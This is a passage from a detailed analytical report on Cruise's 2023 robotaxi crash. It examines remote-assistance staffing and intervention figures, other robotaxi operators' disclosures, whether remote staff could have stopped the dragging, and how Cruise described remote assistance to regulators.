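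Marcus and Koopman disagree about what frequent requests for remote assistance mean. Marcus treats them as a sign of limited ability, while Koopman thinks they may also be a sign of caution. If regulators published only the number of requests, companies would have a reason to reduce it, as Koopman fears. Publishing the reasons for the requests and what the assistants did would answer Marcus's question with less risk of discouraging requests.

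Cummings and Koopman both think Cruise's design gave people too little power in an emergency, but they emphasize different safeguards. A stop button works only if someone is connected, notices the danger and presses it in time, whereas a rule requiring the car to wait takes effect before anyone connects. A company could adopt both, and the wait would give the person more time to understand the scene.

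Vogt and the critics largely agree about how often the cars asked for help. Vogt emphasized the small share of driving time that help took up, and the critics emphasized the short distance between requests. Both can be accurate, since a car can make many short requests. Their main disagreement is about how the cars would have driven without help and how much Cruise should have told the public about that help.

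Cruise's position is harder to reconcile with Koopman's. Cruise could have programmed its cars to wait for an assistant after every collision that might have involved a pedestrian. But an assistant who decides whether such a car may move is doing safety work. Cruise could then no longer have described the assistant's role as merely helping the car find its way, even if it still held the car responsible for steering and braking.

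Quinn Emanuel's explanation is compatible with all these views because it concerns what happened after the dragging. Koopman accepts much of it and writes that the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. But full disclosure on October 3 would not have helped the pedestrian. The explanation conflicts with the other views only if Cruise or GM treats better leadership and reporting as a sufficient remedy, since an honest and well-run company could still operate a car that drives off after hitting someone.

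### The questions of fact

The remaining disagreements depend largely on five questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

- What did the assistants do during a typical session, and what would the car have done without them? Vogt's account is stronger if most requests were precautionary. The critics' account is stronger if the cars would often have become stuck or driven dangerously.
- What had Cruise told the public and its regulators about this help before the crash? The accusation that the help was hidden depends on the answer, however much help there was.
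- How quickly could an assistant have connected, understood the scene and acted? Cummings's stop button would have needed enough time while the car was moving. Koopman's proposal would have needed an assistant to recognize, from a stationary car, that someone might be underneath.
- Had Cruise claimed safety credit for its remote assistants? If it had, its own safety reasoning conflicted with the claim that they only gave advice.
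- Did the DMV suspend Cruise because of how the car behaved, because of what the company disclosed, or both? Quinn Emanuel's explanation requires disclosure to have been decisive.

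## How often the cars asked for help and how many people answered

The argument about Cruise's remote staff is based on a few numbers that appeared within days of each other in early November 2023. Cruise had already stopped its driverless service, so the numbers describe the fleet as it ran before the stop.

The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and that these workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes the newspaper as saying that staff frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" after it signaled a problem. Staffing levels and intervention rates are separate measures, but a reader who saw them together could easily picture more than one person steering each car remotely.

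Vogt objected to what the newspaper had counted but did not dispute the range of 2.5 to 5 miles. Teslarati quotes him as saying that sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of the cars' time in driverless mode. Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo then told CNBC that a car typically started a session every 4 to 5 miles and that Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The assistants had to pass background and driving record checks and complete two weeks of training before starting work.

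The spokesperson's range of 4 to 5 miles is compatible with the newspaper's range of 2.5 to 5, although Teslarati treated it as a correction. Cruise gave the end of the range more flattering to its cars, and the figures may also cover different cities or months.

Some people changed the meaning of the numbers when they repeated them. Michigan Public (2023) reported that remote workers had to "intervene to control" the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, although Cruise said its assistants did not control the cars. The roboticist Brooks wrote that people were intervening in "almost 5 percent of the rides," but Cruise's figure was a share of driving time. If sessions began at random points and averaged one every 4.5 miles, about half of all three-mile rides would have included at least one. Brooks therefore understated how many rides involved a session, but he also counted every session as an intervention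 by a person.

### Four ways to count help

Much of this confusion comes from using one word, "intervention," for four different events. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a double-parked van and asks for help:

- **A session begins.** The car opens a connection to the remote center. If the van drives off a moment later, the car continues by itself and nobody needs to look.
- **A person answers.** An assistant looks at the scene and responds, perhaps by agreeing that the car should stay where it is.
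- **The answer changes what the car does.** The assistant suggests a path around the van, and the car takes it.
- **The answer averts harm.** The car was about to pull out in front of a cyclist, and the assistant told it to wait.

Each event can happen only if the previous one has, so no count can be larger than the one before it. Cruise and the Times published a rate only for sessions begun, the largest of the four counts.

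Vogt's statement that the cars resolved "many" sessions before a person answered is the only guide to how often people did answer. If "many" meant a fifth of all sessions, a person answered about once every 5.6 miles. If it meant four fifths, a person answered about once every 22 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Vogt wrote.

Vogt's figure of 2 to 4 percent of the time seems to overstate how long people were actively helping. He gave it as a total for all sessions, directly after describing some that ended before a person looked, so it seems to include time when a car had asked for help but nobody was giving it yet.

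Sessions that changed a car's behavior are hard to count because an assistant who says yes to a quick confirmation request leaves the car's plan unaltered but may set the car in motion. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven other operators how often a person's input "alters the vehicle's driving plan." *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the driverless trucking company Aurora, reproduces the question. Under that wording, a company could reasonably leave out every session in which an assistant approved a plan the vehicle had already proposed. Approving such proposals is a large part of the assistant's job at May Mobility, another of the seven.

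In its statements that November, Cruise did not give a figure for how much harm its remote assistants had prevented. To calculate one, a company would have to establish what the car would have done without the assistant's answer, for instance by replaying the recorded scene in simulation. In many cases the car would probably have stayed where it was, so the assistant would have prevented only a delay.

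A fair count would also subtract the sessions that made things worse. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Senator Markey's office, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice.

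### Reconciling the two staffing figures

Cruise's figure of one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, or 0.05 to 0.07 people per car, counts only the assistants on duty at one moment. The Times reported a much higher figure, 1.5 people per car, because it counted everyone who worked in operations.

On the 40-hour week that Mathews describes, keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 employees (168 ÷ 40). That is 0.21 employees per car if each post covers 20 cars, or 0.28 if it covers 15. Vacations, sick days and training would raise these figures somewhat, for example to 0.25 and 0.33 if each post needed five people. Running fewer cars at quiet times of day would lower them.

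For a fleet of 100 cars, Cruise would therefore employ about 21 to 28 assistants, with five to seven on duty at any time. By the Times figure, the same fleet would have 150 operations workers, so the assistants would make up between a seventh and a fifth of them. The rest could include customer service staff, dispatchers and the people who went out to disabled cars, though the published figures don't show exactly which jobs the newspaper counted.

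The figure of 1.5 workers per car is therefore poor evidence that people were driving the cars, and better evidence about labor costs. An ordinary taxi running day and night would need 4.2 drivers on the same 40-hour week, not counting anyone who cleaned or dispatched it. Cruise's cars needed fewer workers, but more than the word "driverless" suggests.

### How busy the assistants were

Cruise's figures suggest that an assistant who handled one session at a time would have been busy for roughly 30 to 80 percent of the shift, or less if many sessions ended before a person looked. The low end assumes that each car spent 2 percent of its time in sessions and each assistant covered 15 cars, for an average of 0.3 open sessions per assistant. The high end assumes 4 percent and 20 cars, for an average of 0.8.

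Estimating the length of a session requires the cars' average speed, which Cruise did not include in these statements. Ten miles an hour is a reasonable assumption for city driving with stops at lights. At that speed a car takes 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 2 to 4 percent of that time is about 32 to 65 seconds. If the cars averaged 15 mph, the range would fall to about 22 to 43 seconds.

These averages combine sessions of very different lengths. If half of the sessions lasted five seconds, the other half would have to average one to two minutes to produce the same total.

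At 10 mph, each car would start a little more than two sessions an hour. This fits the rate of a few times an hour given in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, a short post by the technology writer Brad Templeton (2023). With 15 to 20 cars per assistant, each assistant on duty would get a new session every 80 to 110 seconds. The job was thus a steady stream of short, unrelated problems on different streets, which would have left little opportunity to follow any one car.

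Average load also doesn't show what happens when several cars ask for help at once. Suppose that 100 cars share a pool of assistants, requests arrive at random, and each assistant handles one at a time. Under the lightest load in Cruise's figures, seven assistants would have about two sessions open on average. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that sessions vary widely in length, puts the chance that all seven would be busy when a new request arrived at well under 1 percent. Under the heaviest load, five assistants would have four sessions open on average, and the chance that all five would be busy would be about 55 percent.

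The heavy-load case probably overstates the problem, because it assumes every session needs a person from start to finish. Cruise could also have moved collisions to the front of the line. On October 2 an assistant connected within seconds, which suggests that a staff shortage did not delay help that night. Still, the ratio of assistants to cars is a poor guide to how long a car would wait. Both cases fall within the ranges Cruise published, yet a car would almost never wait in one and would usually wait in the other.

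### Why none of these figures measures safety

Cruise's statistics would have counted the October 2 session like any of the thousands of others. If the car had never contacted remote assistance in Arizona, its request rate would have looked slightly better. A count of requests does not show when a car should have asked for help but did not, or when it asked but moved before anyone could reply.

The rate of requests also depends on how readily engineers program the cars to ask for help. If Cruise had programmed its software to wait ten seconds longer before opening a session, more of the vans blocking its cars would have moved in the meantime, and the number of sessions would have fallen without any improvement in the cars' driving.

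The share of assisted time is also a weak measure because it gives every second equal weight. A minute spent choosing a route around roadworks adds far more to the total than two seconds spent deciding whether to move with a pedestrian nearby. A fleet could therefore have a very low share and still depend on people for its most dangerous decisions, or have a high share made up almost entirely of harmless delays.

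Templeton wrote in the post that the frequency of requests "seems bad but it's not about safety." This is right about the published numbers, but the sessions themselves did affect safety, since some of them ended with a person telling a car that it could go. The school bus case shows how such an answer can put others at risk.

Measuring safety would require starting from dangerous situations instead of requests for help, and recording how many times a car came close to injuring someone, whether a remote assistant was connected in time, and whether the assistant's answer improved the outcome. Staffing ratios would matter because they affect how quickly someone can respond, but they could not substitute for these records.

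### What other operators have disclosed

Cruise's statements remain unusually specific. The table compares them with what three other robotaxi operators told Senator Markey in February and March 2026.

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 | Tesla, 2026 | Zoox, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | One per 15 to 20 driverless cars | About 70 for more than 3,000 vehicles | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
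| Distance between sessions | 4 to 5 miles | Withheld | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Sessions the car resolved itself | "Many" | "A vast majority" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Remote driving | None | None; a 2 mph tool for clearing a fast road, unused outside training | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | None |

At a congressional hearing in early February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, declined to say how many remote staff the company had, Futurism reported. Later that month, under pressure, Waymo (2026) announced that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. The total includes a specialist team in the United States that deals with collisions and emergency services. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

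Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, or about 43 vehicles per agent, more than twice Cruise's ratio. This overstates the difference if Cruise counted only cars in service, because Waymo's fleet includes vehicles that are charging or parked. Mileage is a better comparison. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. Cruise's 15 to 20 cars per agent would have covered 150 to 200 miles in an hour, assuming an average speed of 10 mph. Each Waymo agent therefore supported roughly twice as much driving.

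The staffing figures are not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars need much less help than Cruise's did. Seventy Waymo agents working without a pause could give each mile of driving about 10.6 seconds of attention. Cruise's cars, at 10 mph, spent between 7 and 14 seconds of each mile in remote assistance sessions, so Waymo's maximum falls within Cruise's range. Waymo's agents are presumably not busy every second, so its actual figure must be lower, but only Waymo knows how much lower.

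In its letter to Markey, Waymo described the number of requests as "not material" to understanding how well its cars perform, because the cars usually resolve a request before an agent "even provides an answer." Vogt defended Cruise in a similar way, but he was describing sessions that ended before a person looked. Waymo's wording could include cases in which an agent was already studying the scene.

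Waymo also wrote that its rate of requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave no figures. It classed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the ratio can be estimated from two numbers in the same letter. That estimate holds only for February 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September, Waymo's service had grown from six cities to 13 metropolitan areas and the company was keeping its exact fleet sizes private.

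Tesla told Markey that its remote staff worked in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many there were. It didn't answer his question about how often its cars got remote help. Tesla's staff have more control over a car than Cruise said its assistants had. They can move a car a short distance forward or backward. When other measures have failed, they can also take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. A single Tesla session could therefore involve much more human control than many of Cruise's, so comparing the two companies' session rates would be misleading even if Tesla published its own.

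Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, gave no staffing numbers but said it monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they are overstretched, it can call in more people, transfer sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Zoox therefore treats the supply of remote staff as a limit on how many cars it can run. A fixed staffing ratio such as Cruise's does not show whether the company would withdraw cars if its staff fell behind on requests.

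Some of the companies that withheld their intervention rates from Markey explained why. Waymo argued that competitors could use the data to track its engineering progress. May Mobility wrote that companies have no standard way of counting, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading." The confusion over Cruise's figures in 2023 supports May Mobility's point. It also supports having regulators define the measures, since a common definition would remove most of the difficulty of comparing the numbers.

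Of the seven companies, only Motional gave figures in its letter for why its cars asked for help. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. Motional attributes the fall to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew. Without the total number of requests, there is no way to tell how much less help the cars needed.

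## Whether a remote assistant could have prevented the dragging

By the time an assistant in Arizona could have reacted, the car had been pulling forward for several seconds and was probably coming to its final stop, so an order from the assistant could have shortened the dragging slightly at best. If the car had stayed at its first stop until an assistant confirmed it could move, the dragging would almost certainly not have happened. Both conclusions depend on when the assistants connected, what they could see, and whether they had any way to stop a moving car.

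### What reached the assistants

The car first sent a three-second video clip to Arizona. Luu describes it as a low-resolution recording of the three seconds immediately after the collision, with sound and four camera views. Koopman writes that it showed the initial impact but not the dragging. If Luu's description is right, the clip included roughly the first 1.2 seconds of the pullover. A 14-second clip with nine camera views and no sound followed about three minutes after the crash. It showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but not the pullover.

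The assistants also received live video and sound. In Koopman's timeline, they had both within five seconds of the collision, apparently with a slight delay. Koopman cites two pages of the Quinn Emanuel report for this. One contains notes of interviews with assistants, which give no times, and the other contains answers that Cruise's staff prepared for a meeting with the DMV, so the five-second figure probably comes from those answers. The figure is hard to check because the investigators published no detailed analysis of the center's logs.

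Cruise gave two accounts of when remote assistance connected that seem to conflict, but both can be true if the connection opened partway through the car's movement, as Koopman's timeline implies. West, the chief operating officer, said in a message the morning after the crash that the car had moved before the assistants connected. Two weeks later, Cruise told the DMV that remote assistance was connected while the car was moving forward.

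The best evidence of what the assistants noticed is Cruise's notes from its interviews with them. One assistant had seen "ped flung onto hood of AV" and said "you could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side." Quinn Emanuel never interviewed either person, so its lawyers could not ask whether the assistants were describing the live feed or a recording.

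The pedestrian was on the hood only around the moment of impact, before anyone had connected, so the first assistant must have seen that part in a recording. The timing of "the bumps" is less clear. In one passage, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers report them together with the impact, which would fit the front wheel running over the pedestrian a quarter of a second after contact. In their recommendations, the lawyers place the bumps during the car's later movement.

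Some evidence supports the later time. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, reviewed the center's data early the next morning. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it drove on, Wood replied that he believed so and that the video could be seen "moving vertically." An assistant watching the same pictures live might have noticed the jolts. But Wood already knew that someone had been underneath, and he could study the recording for as long as he needed.

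Koopman writes that the remote assistance team "seemed to know of the dragging essentially immediately." The interview notes only suggest that one person knew the car had hit a pedestrian and another knew it was pulling over. They don't suggest that either had put the two facts together while the car was still moving. An assistant on shift that night told Mathews that nobody made a formal announcement in the control room. Some people there learned of the crash from the 14-second clip, which did not include the dragging.

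Wood gave a more confident answer when he met NHTSA on October 3. An official asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and Wood said yes. He gave the same answer about the car's sensors, although the software had lost track of the pedestrian. Wood may have meant only that the cameras had captured the pedestrian's legs. His answer does not show that an assistant had recognized the danger before the car stopped.

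The assistants did know enough to call for help, because the first clip made it clear that the car had hit a pedestrian. Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise alerted the emergency services. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. An assistant could probably have called sooner, without needing a split-second reaction or any control over the car. The apparent failure to call suggests that Cruise had not prepared its center well for emergencies.

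### Who rated the collision as minor

The remote assistants' opinion of the crash could not have caused the pullover, because the software had decided to pull over before any of them connected. Quinn Emanuel was also most likely mistaken in attributing the "minor collision" rating to remote assistance. The notes the law firm was describing, as Luu transcribes them, do not mention the assistants, and according to Exponent, the car's own software estimated the severity.

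The confusion also affects accounts of how Cruise classified the crash. About 20 minutes afterward, the company's incident response team rated it "Sev-1," Cruise's category for minor collisions. Koopman traces that rating to the assistants, relying on the same sentence in the Quinn Emanuel report. But Koopman notes that Quinn Emanuel found no indication that anyone at Cruise had spoken to the assistants until an internal review later that month, and suggests that the assistants may have sent written messages instead.

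That is possible, but if the lawyers' sentence is a mistake, there is little reason to think the assistants rated the crash at all. One of them had seen a person thrown onto the hood and was unlikely to have reported that as minor. The incident team might have taken its rating from the car's software, or chosen it before anyone had described the crash properly. The rating affected how quickly Cruise's managers responded, but it could not have affected the car, which had made its final stop long before.

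### Whether the assistants could stop a moving car

In a message the morning after the crash, West wrote that the car was looking for a place to pull over "before e-stop hit," which could mean that an assistant intervened. An e-stop, or emergency stop, is often a button that a person presses. If an assistant had pressed one, remote assistance would have limited the pedestrian's injuries.

The other evidence suggests that the car's software made the final stop. Exponent attributed that stop to the wheel fault. It also uses "emergency stop" as the name of an automatic maneuver, so West could have used the term without meaning a button. On October 16, Cruise told the DMV that a second automatic response had stopped the car and that "RA input occurs after this stop." Exponent worked from the car's recorded data, while West was repeating what he had heard in a meeting.

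Cruise also had a strong reason to mention any such intervention. After the DMV suspended its permits, evidence that an employee in Arizona had seen the danger and stopped the car would have helped its defense. The company instead said the car stopped because it detected interference with its tire.

It is less clear whether the assistants had a stop command they did not use. Firefighters and police told the assistant to disable the car, power it down and make sure it would not move. The DMV later asked for video up to when police told the assistant to "disable the autonomous technology." These requests suggest that officials thought an assistant could immobilize a parked car, but they do not show that an assistant could quickly stop one during a maneuver.

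Cummings's complaint about the missing red button implies that the remote assistants could not stop the car. The published parts of the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports don't describe the assistants' controls in enough detail to confirm this. Even a stop button that worked instantly would have come too late to prevent the dragging.

### What an order to stop could have achieved

If the assistants had had a stop command that reached the car instantly, the only delay would have been the time an assistant needed to recognize the danger and act. Exponent cites research on the reaction times of drivers, who must detect something, identify it as a hazard, decide what to do and then do it. Most drivers do this within 1.5 seconds when the hazard is directly ahead and easy to identify. For an unexpected hazard at night, Exponent's range extends to 3 seconds.

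A range of 1.5 to 3 seconds is optimistic for an assistant. Exponent's drivers are already looking at the road and know where they are, while an assistant has to turn to a new session, make sense of several camera views of an unfamiliar street and find the right command. This report uses the driver figures because nobody appears to have published a test of how long this took Cruise's staff.

If the assistant connected five seconds after contact, the order to stop would have reached the car between 6.5 and 8 seconds after contact. By then the car had already entered the degraded state that made it stop, which happened at 5.8 seconds. It came to rest at 8.8 seconds, so the order would have arrived 0.8 to 2.3 seconds before it stopped.

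An order from a remote assistant to stop would have made little difference. The car covered about 20 feet in seven seconds, an average of roughly 2 mph. If it was moving at that speed when it entered the degraded state and then slowed evenly, it had about four feet left to travel. An order that stopped it instantly at 6.5 seconds would have shortened the dragging by about two and a half feet, and one at 8 seconds by about four inches. The car may have been moving faster than its average at that point, which would make these reductions proportionally larger, but network and brake delays would have made them smaller in practice.

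Koopman's five seconds is an upper limit, and an earlier connection would have helped more. If the assistant connected at three seconds, the order could have arrived between 4.5 and 6 seconds, but by then the car would have been pulling forward for at least 2.7 seconds. To prevent the dragging entirely, the order would have had to arrive during the pause of about a twentieth of a second before the car began to move.

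Watching the recorded clip first would have taken too long. If the clip covered the three seconds after the collision, an assistant who watched it from start to finish would have been done six seconds after the collision at the earliest, because recording and watching it would each have taken three seconds. Adding the same reaction time puts the order at 7.5 to 9 seconds, and the later end of that range falls after the car had stopped by itself.

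The same order would have helped far more if the pedestrian's body had not disturbed the wheel, because the pullover could then have continued for up to 100 feet. At a constant 7.7 mph, the highest speed it reached that night, the car would have covered about 53 feet by 6.5 seconds and 70 feet by 8 seconds. At its actual average speed, it would have covered only about 13 to 18 feet. The order could therefore have cut 30 to 87 feet from a 100-foot pullover, less the few feet needed for braking.

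This case is a better test of Cruise's design than the October 2 crash, because the wheel fault was luck. A stop command here would have reduced the danger to the pedestrian, who would still have been dragged at least several feet. Cummings is right that such a command could matter, but it would not have made much difference to the injuries on October 2.

### If the car had waited for a person

After any collision that might involve a person, Koopman's proposed waiting rule would keep the car at its first stop until an assistant confirmed that it could move. If the connection failed, the car would stay still, whereas a car that depended on a stop command from the assistant would keep moving. The assistant could take five minutes to understand the scene without the car's movement making any injuries worse.

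Cruise's software had enough information to trigger such a rule, because it was already treating the object as a possible person. Its mistakes about the side of the impact and the edge of the lane would not have mattered. The first impact would still have injured the pedestrian, but the car would not have dragged them.

The assistant would also have had to give the right answer, which was likely on October 2 because one assistant reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood. The left-side camera showed the pedestrian's legs, and the 14-second clip, which arrived a few minutes later, would have shown how the pedestrian came to be in front of the car. Emergency responders reached the scene within about eight minutes and could speak to the assistant through the car.

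Other crashes would be harder to judge, because a person could be under the car, out of every camera's view, or the collision could have damaged the cameras. An assistant who only looked for a body on the screen might see an empty street and approve the move. It would be safer to instruct assistants to account for the person or object the car hit before approving a move, and to send someone to the scene if they can't.

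A strict rule could also make assistants careless. Cruise's software defined a possible person so broadly that the rule would stop the car even after it hit a trash bag. After dozens of harmless cases, an assistant might begin to approve moves without looking carefully. A separate team for collisions, like the one Waymo described in 2026, would reduce this risk because its members would expect serious cases.

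In its November 2023 recall filing, Cruise stated that a software update would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The update fixes the known fault directly and does not depend on remote assistants in Arizona, but it is reliable only in situations that engineers have anticipated and tested. In other situations, a waiting rule gives some protection, provided the software recognizes that the car has hit something.

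A safety driver in the car, Koopman's preferred safeguard, could have acted sooner. With the same range of reaction times, a driver who responded to the impact would have braked 1.5 to 3 seconds after contact. Braking at 1.5 seconds would have kept the car from pulling forward at all, and braking at 3 seconds would have ended the movement after a little over a second. A driver alarmed by the Nissan's collision might already have been braking.

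A safety driver could also have got out to look, called 911 and moved the car when it was safe. These are large advantages, but each car would need its own driver, and the point of Cruise's business was to remove that driver. With a waiting rule, the company could have kept its remote center at roughly its existing size and accepted some extra delays on the road.

### The cost in blocked streets

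Those delays were a sensitive subject in San Francisco. Koopman writes that by the time of the crash, city emergency responders had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. The city also objected to Cruise cars that sat disabled in traffic or held up transit vehicles. A former employee told Mathews that cars had frozen in the middle of four-way stops. On August 12, 2023, two days after the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion, the Los Angeles Times reported that a long line of stalled Cruise cars had clogged streets in North Beach.

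A stopped car can block an ambulance or a fire engine and delay help for someone who has nothing to do with the car. This risk is the best argument against making cars wait, and it means Cruise's pullover maneuver had a legitimate safety purpose.

Before the October crash, regulators had been pressing Cruise to keep its cars moving, but they had also recently restricted its fleet. On August 17, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring a passenger in the robotaxi. The DMV then reduced the number of cars Cruise could operate at one time, by 50 percent according to a TechCrunch headline that Koopman cites. Koopman calls the limit "a sort of probation."

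The fleet cut came after a Cruise car failed to yield, not after one stopped for too long. It therefore gave Cruise a reason to make its cars more cautious around emergency vehicles, but not to make them drive away after hitting someone. A general preference for clearing the road addressed only one of the two dangers the company had to deal with.

How disruptive the rule would have been depends on how often it would have applied. Quinn Emanuel described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. A rule that stopped cars only after real collisions with people would therefore have blocked very few streets. False alarms would have been more common, but Cruise did not publish how often its cars hit small or unidentified objects.

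Waiting for a remote assistant adds little delay after a real collision with a pedestrian, because police and firefighters need the car to stay where it is while they help the injured person, as they did on October 2. The extra delay comes mainly from harmless collisions, and an assistant who connects within seconds could often release the car in under a minute. Most of the stalled cars that San Francisco complained about had different causes, such as software faults that left a car waiting for a field team, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how many stops a narrow waiting rule would add.

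A wider rule can block much of a city when many cars need an answer at once, even if it seems to cause little delay for one car. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), an SFist summary of a CNN investigation, notes that Waymo's cars froze in large numbers during a citywide power outage in San Francisco. It links to a December 2025 SFist story, which reported that at intersections the cars had been looking for remote confirmation from people.

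A power outage can affect traffic lights across a city and cause a sudden rush of requests, while collisions usually happen one at a time. A rule limited to possible collisions with people would therefore be much less likely to overwhelm a remote center, especially if the center answered those requests first. The outage is a good reason to keep the rule narrow and have spare staff, but it is weak evidence against waiting after a crash.

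The same investigation found that San Francisco police often had to deal with stalled robotaxis. In Austin, city leaders said Waymo cars had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo replied that such incidents occurred in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. How rare they are matters, but a rare obstruction can still be very serious. Maxwell's summary does not separate cars waiting for human help from cars stopped for other reasons, so it cannot show how much harm the waiting causes.

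Governments have begun to respond to the blocked streets. According to Maxwell, California adopted rules in 2026 that let police cite the operators of driverless cars, and Los Angeles officials were backing a bill to penalize robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews. Such penalties are reasonable for cars that stall because of poor design. If they also apply to a car that stays put because someone may be underneath it, they will give companies a reason to shorten or remove the wait. An exception for stops after a possible collision with a person would avoid this. Emergency crews could still ask the remote assistant to move the car after checking that nobody was trapped.

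## Whether Cruise had counted remote assistance as a safeguard

In the Passenger Safety Plan it filed with the CPUC in December 2022, ten months before the crash, Cruise wrote that after a collision a car would "either relocate to a safe stopping location or immediately stop," depending on the severity. Sensors would automatically alert the Remote Assistance team. Cruise did not write that the car would wait for the team before relocating, and the car did not do so on October 2.

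In that passage, the software makes the car safe and the remote staff learn about it. Elsewhere, Cruise described a larger role for the staff. Some of its statements are about helping a car along its route, and others are about looking after passengers and emergency crews. A few are about reducing a specific crash hazard, such as a car moving while someone is interfering with its controls. Only these last statements could support a claim of safety credit, and a full claim would also need an estimate of how much risk the staff remove.

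### What Cruise and GM told regulators

Most of what Cruise wrote about remote assistants is about keeping cars moving in routine situations. A car that could not get past a blocked road would contact remote assistance within seconds, and an assistant could help it "navigate around the unexpected situation." The assistants did not "perform dynamic driving tasks," which means steering, braking and making moment-to-moment driving decisions.

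A remote assistant could also "help confirm the Cruise AV's classification of the object" in the car's path. This routine help can affect safety, because a car may drive over something the assistant has called harmless. Cruise did not name a hazard that these confirmations would reduce, and it did not publish how often they were right.

Other statements concern help for passengers. If a rider stopped responding, customer support would bring in Remote Assistance and OnStar, GM's emergency call service. A 2018 GM safety report, which Cruise still recommended to first responders in 2022, also describes remote staff as people passengers could reach by pressing a button.

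The CPUC required the plan to cover risks to passengers, but Cruise wrote in its cover letter that its policies also reduced risk for "other vulnerable road users." The plan's section on collisions covers the car's structure, seat belts, airbags and battery, contact with passengers, and the dispatch of field staff. It has no step for checking whether someone is under the car.

The plan's rule about the front seats comes closest to treating remote assistants as a safeguard. Passengers could ride only in the back. If the car detected anyone in front, it would "not operate until a Remote Assistance Advisor" had authorized it to continue. The danger was evidently that someone might interfere with the steering wheel or pedals. Koopman proposes the same arrangement for a car that may have hit a pedestrian. Cruise already had a way to hold a car still until a person released it, but the plan doesn't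 apply it when the car has struck someone.

Cruise attached its guide for police and firefighters to the plan. The guide includes a question about how Cruise would keep a car from driving itself away while emergency crews worked around it. Cruise answered that the car would stop by itself after an incident and that staff could also switch it to manual mode remotely. Cruise had therefore identified a hazard and a remote measure against it, although staff would use that measure after the car had already stopped.

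Cruise also wrote in the guide that its assistants "monitor the fleet at all times" to help keep cars within their approved operating conditions, which excluded heavy fog, for example. This seems to conflict with Koopman's account that nobody continuously supervised the cars' driving, unless "monitor" meant watching a fleet map. Cruise's monitoring tool showed each car's location, operating condition and passenger status, which a person could follow for many cars without watching any of them drive.

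Cruise also wrote in the guide that its staff would "immediately identify an emergency scenario should one occur," a claim that is harder to defend. On October 2 the staff learned within seconds that the car had hit someone, but there is no good evidence that they recognized the dragging while it was happening.

| Cruise's statement | Role of remote staff | Safety credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants help a car around an obstruction | Routine progress | No |
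| Assistants confirm what an object is | Routine progress, with a possible effect on safety | No hazard named |
| Remote Assistance joins the response to an unresponsive rider | Care of passengers | No |
| Staff can disable a stopped car near emergency crews | Care of emergency crews, with a named hazard | Partial: no estimate of the benefit |
| A car with someone in front waits for an assistant | Reduction of a crash hazard | Partial: no estimate of the benefit |
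| Assistants help keep cars within approved conditions | Reduction of a general crash risk | Partial: no estimate of the benefit |

Cruise's filing includes little about what the company had told the DMV. Cruise attached the DMV's approval letter of December 15, 2022, and a description of the approved operating conditions, but not the full application. The letter approved the wider service and does not mention remote staff.

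In February 2022, GM asked the federal regulator NHTSA for an exemption for the Origin, a planned Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. GM's *Origin 555 Petition* said the vehicle would be "operated exclusively by its ADS" (automated driving system). GM wrote that the cars already on the road used the same system, so the petition is relevant to them too.

In its 2022 Federal Register notice about the petition, NHTSA instead wrote that the system operated the Origin "almost entirely," and noted in a footnote that the petition mentions "Cruise Remote Assistance." NHTSA did not explain its wording, but the footnote suggests that the agency considered "exclusively" too strong.

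GM also argued that the Origin would improve road safety partly because Cruise would manage the whole fleet and could "control, adapt, and improve vehicle function." One appendix to the petition is titled "Cruise Back Office, Live Customer Support, and Risk Mitigation," and another covers redundancy and fallback. The title links remote support with reducing risk but does not show which hazard the support was meant to reduce, or by how much. GM asked NHTSA to keep parts of the petition confidential, so the public version is redacted.

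In comments on the petition, published as *FMVSS Exemption Considerations for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Koopman objected to the general approach. Federal safety standards assume that a human driver does certain things, and Koopman argued that an applicant should explain how its design fills that safety role instead of dropping it because there is no driver. The October crash is an example, because a driver who hits someone is expected to stop and look. Cruise had assigned the stopping to software, but its passenger plan does not assign anyone to look before the car moves again.

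### What the degraded-state table shows

Cruise's November 2022 Safety Report contains a clearer division of labor. Exponent reproduced its table of degraded states in the investigation report that Cruise later filed with the CPUC. In simplified form, the five states are:

| State | Problem | What the car does | Who recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
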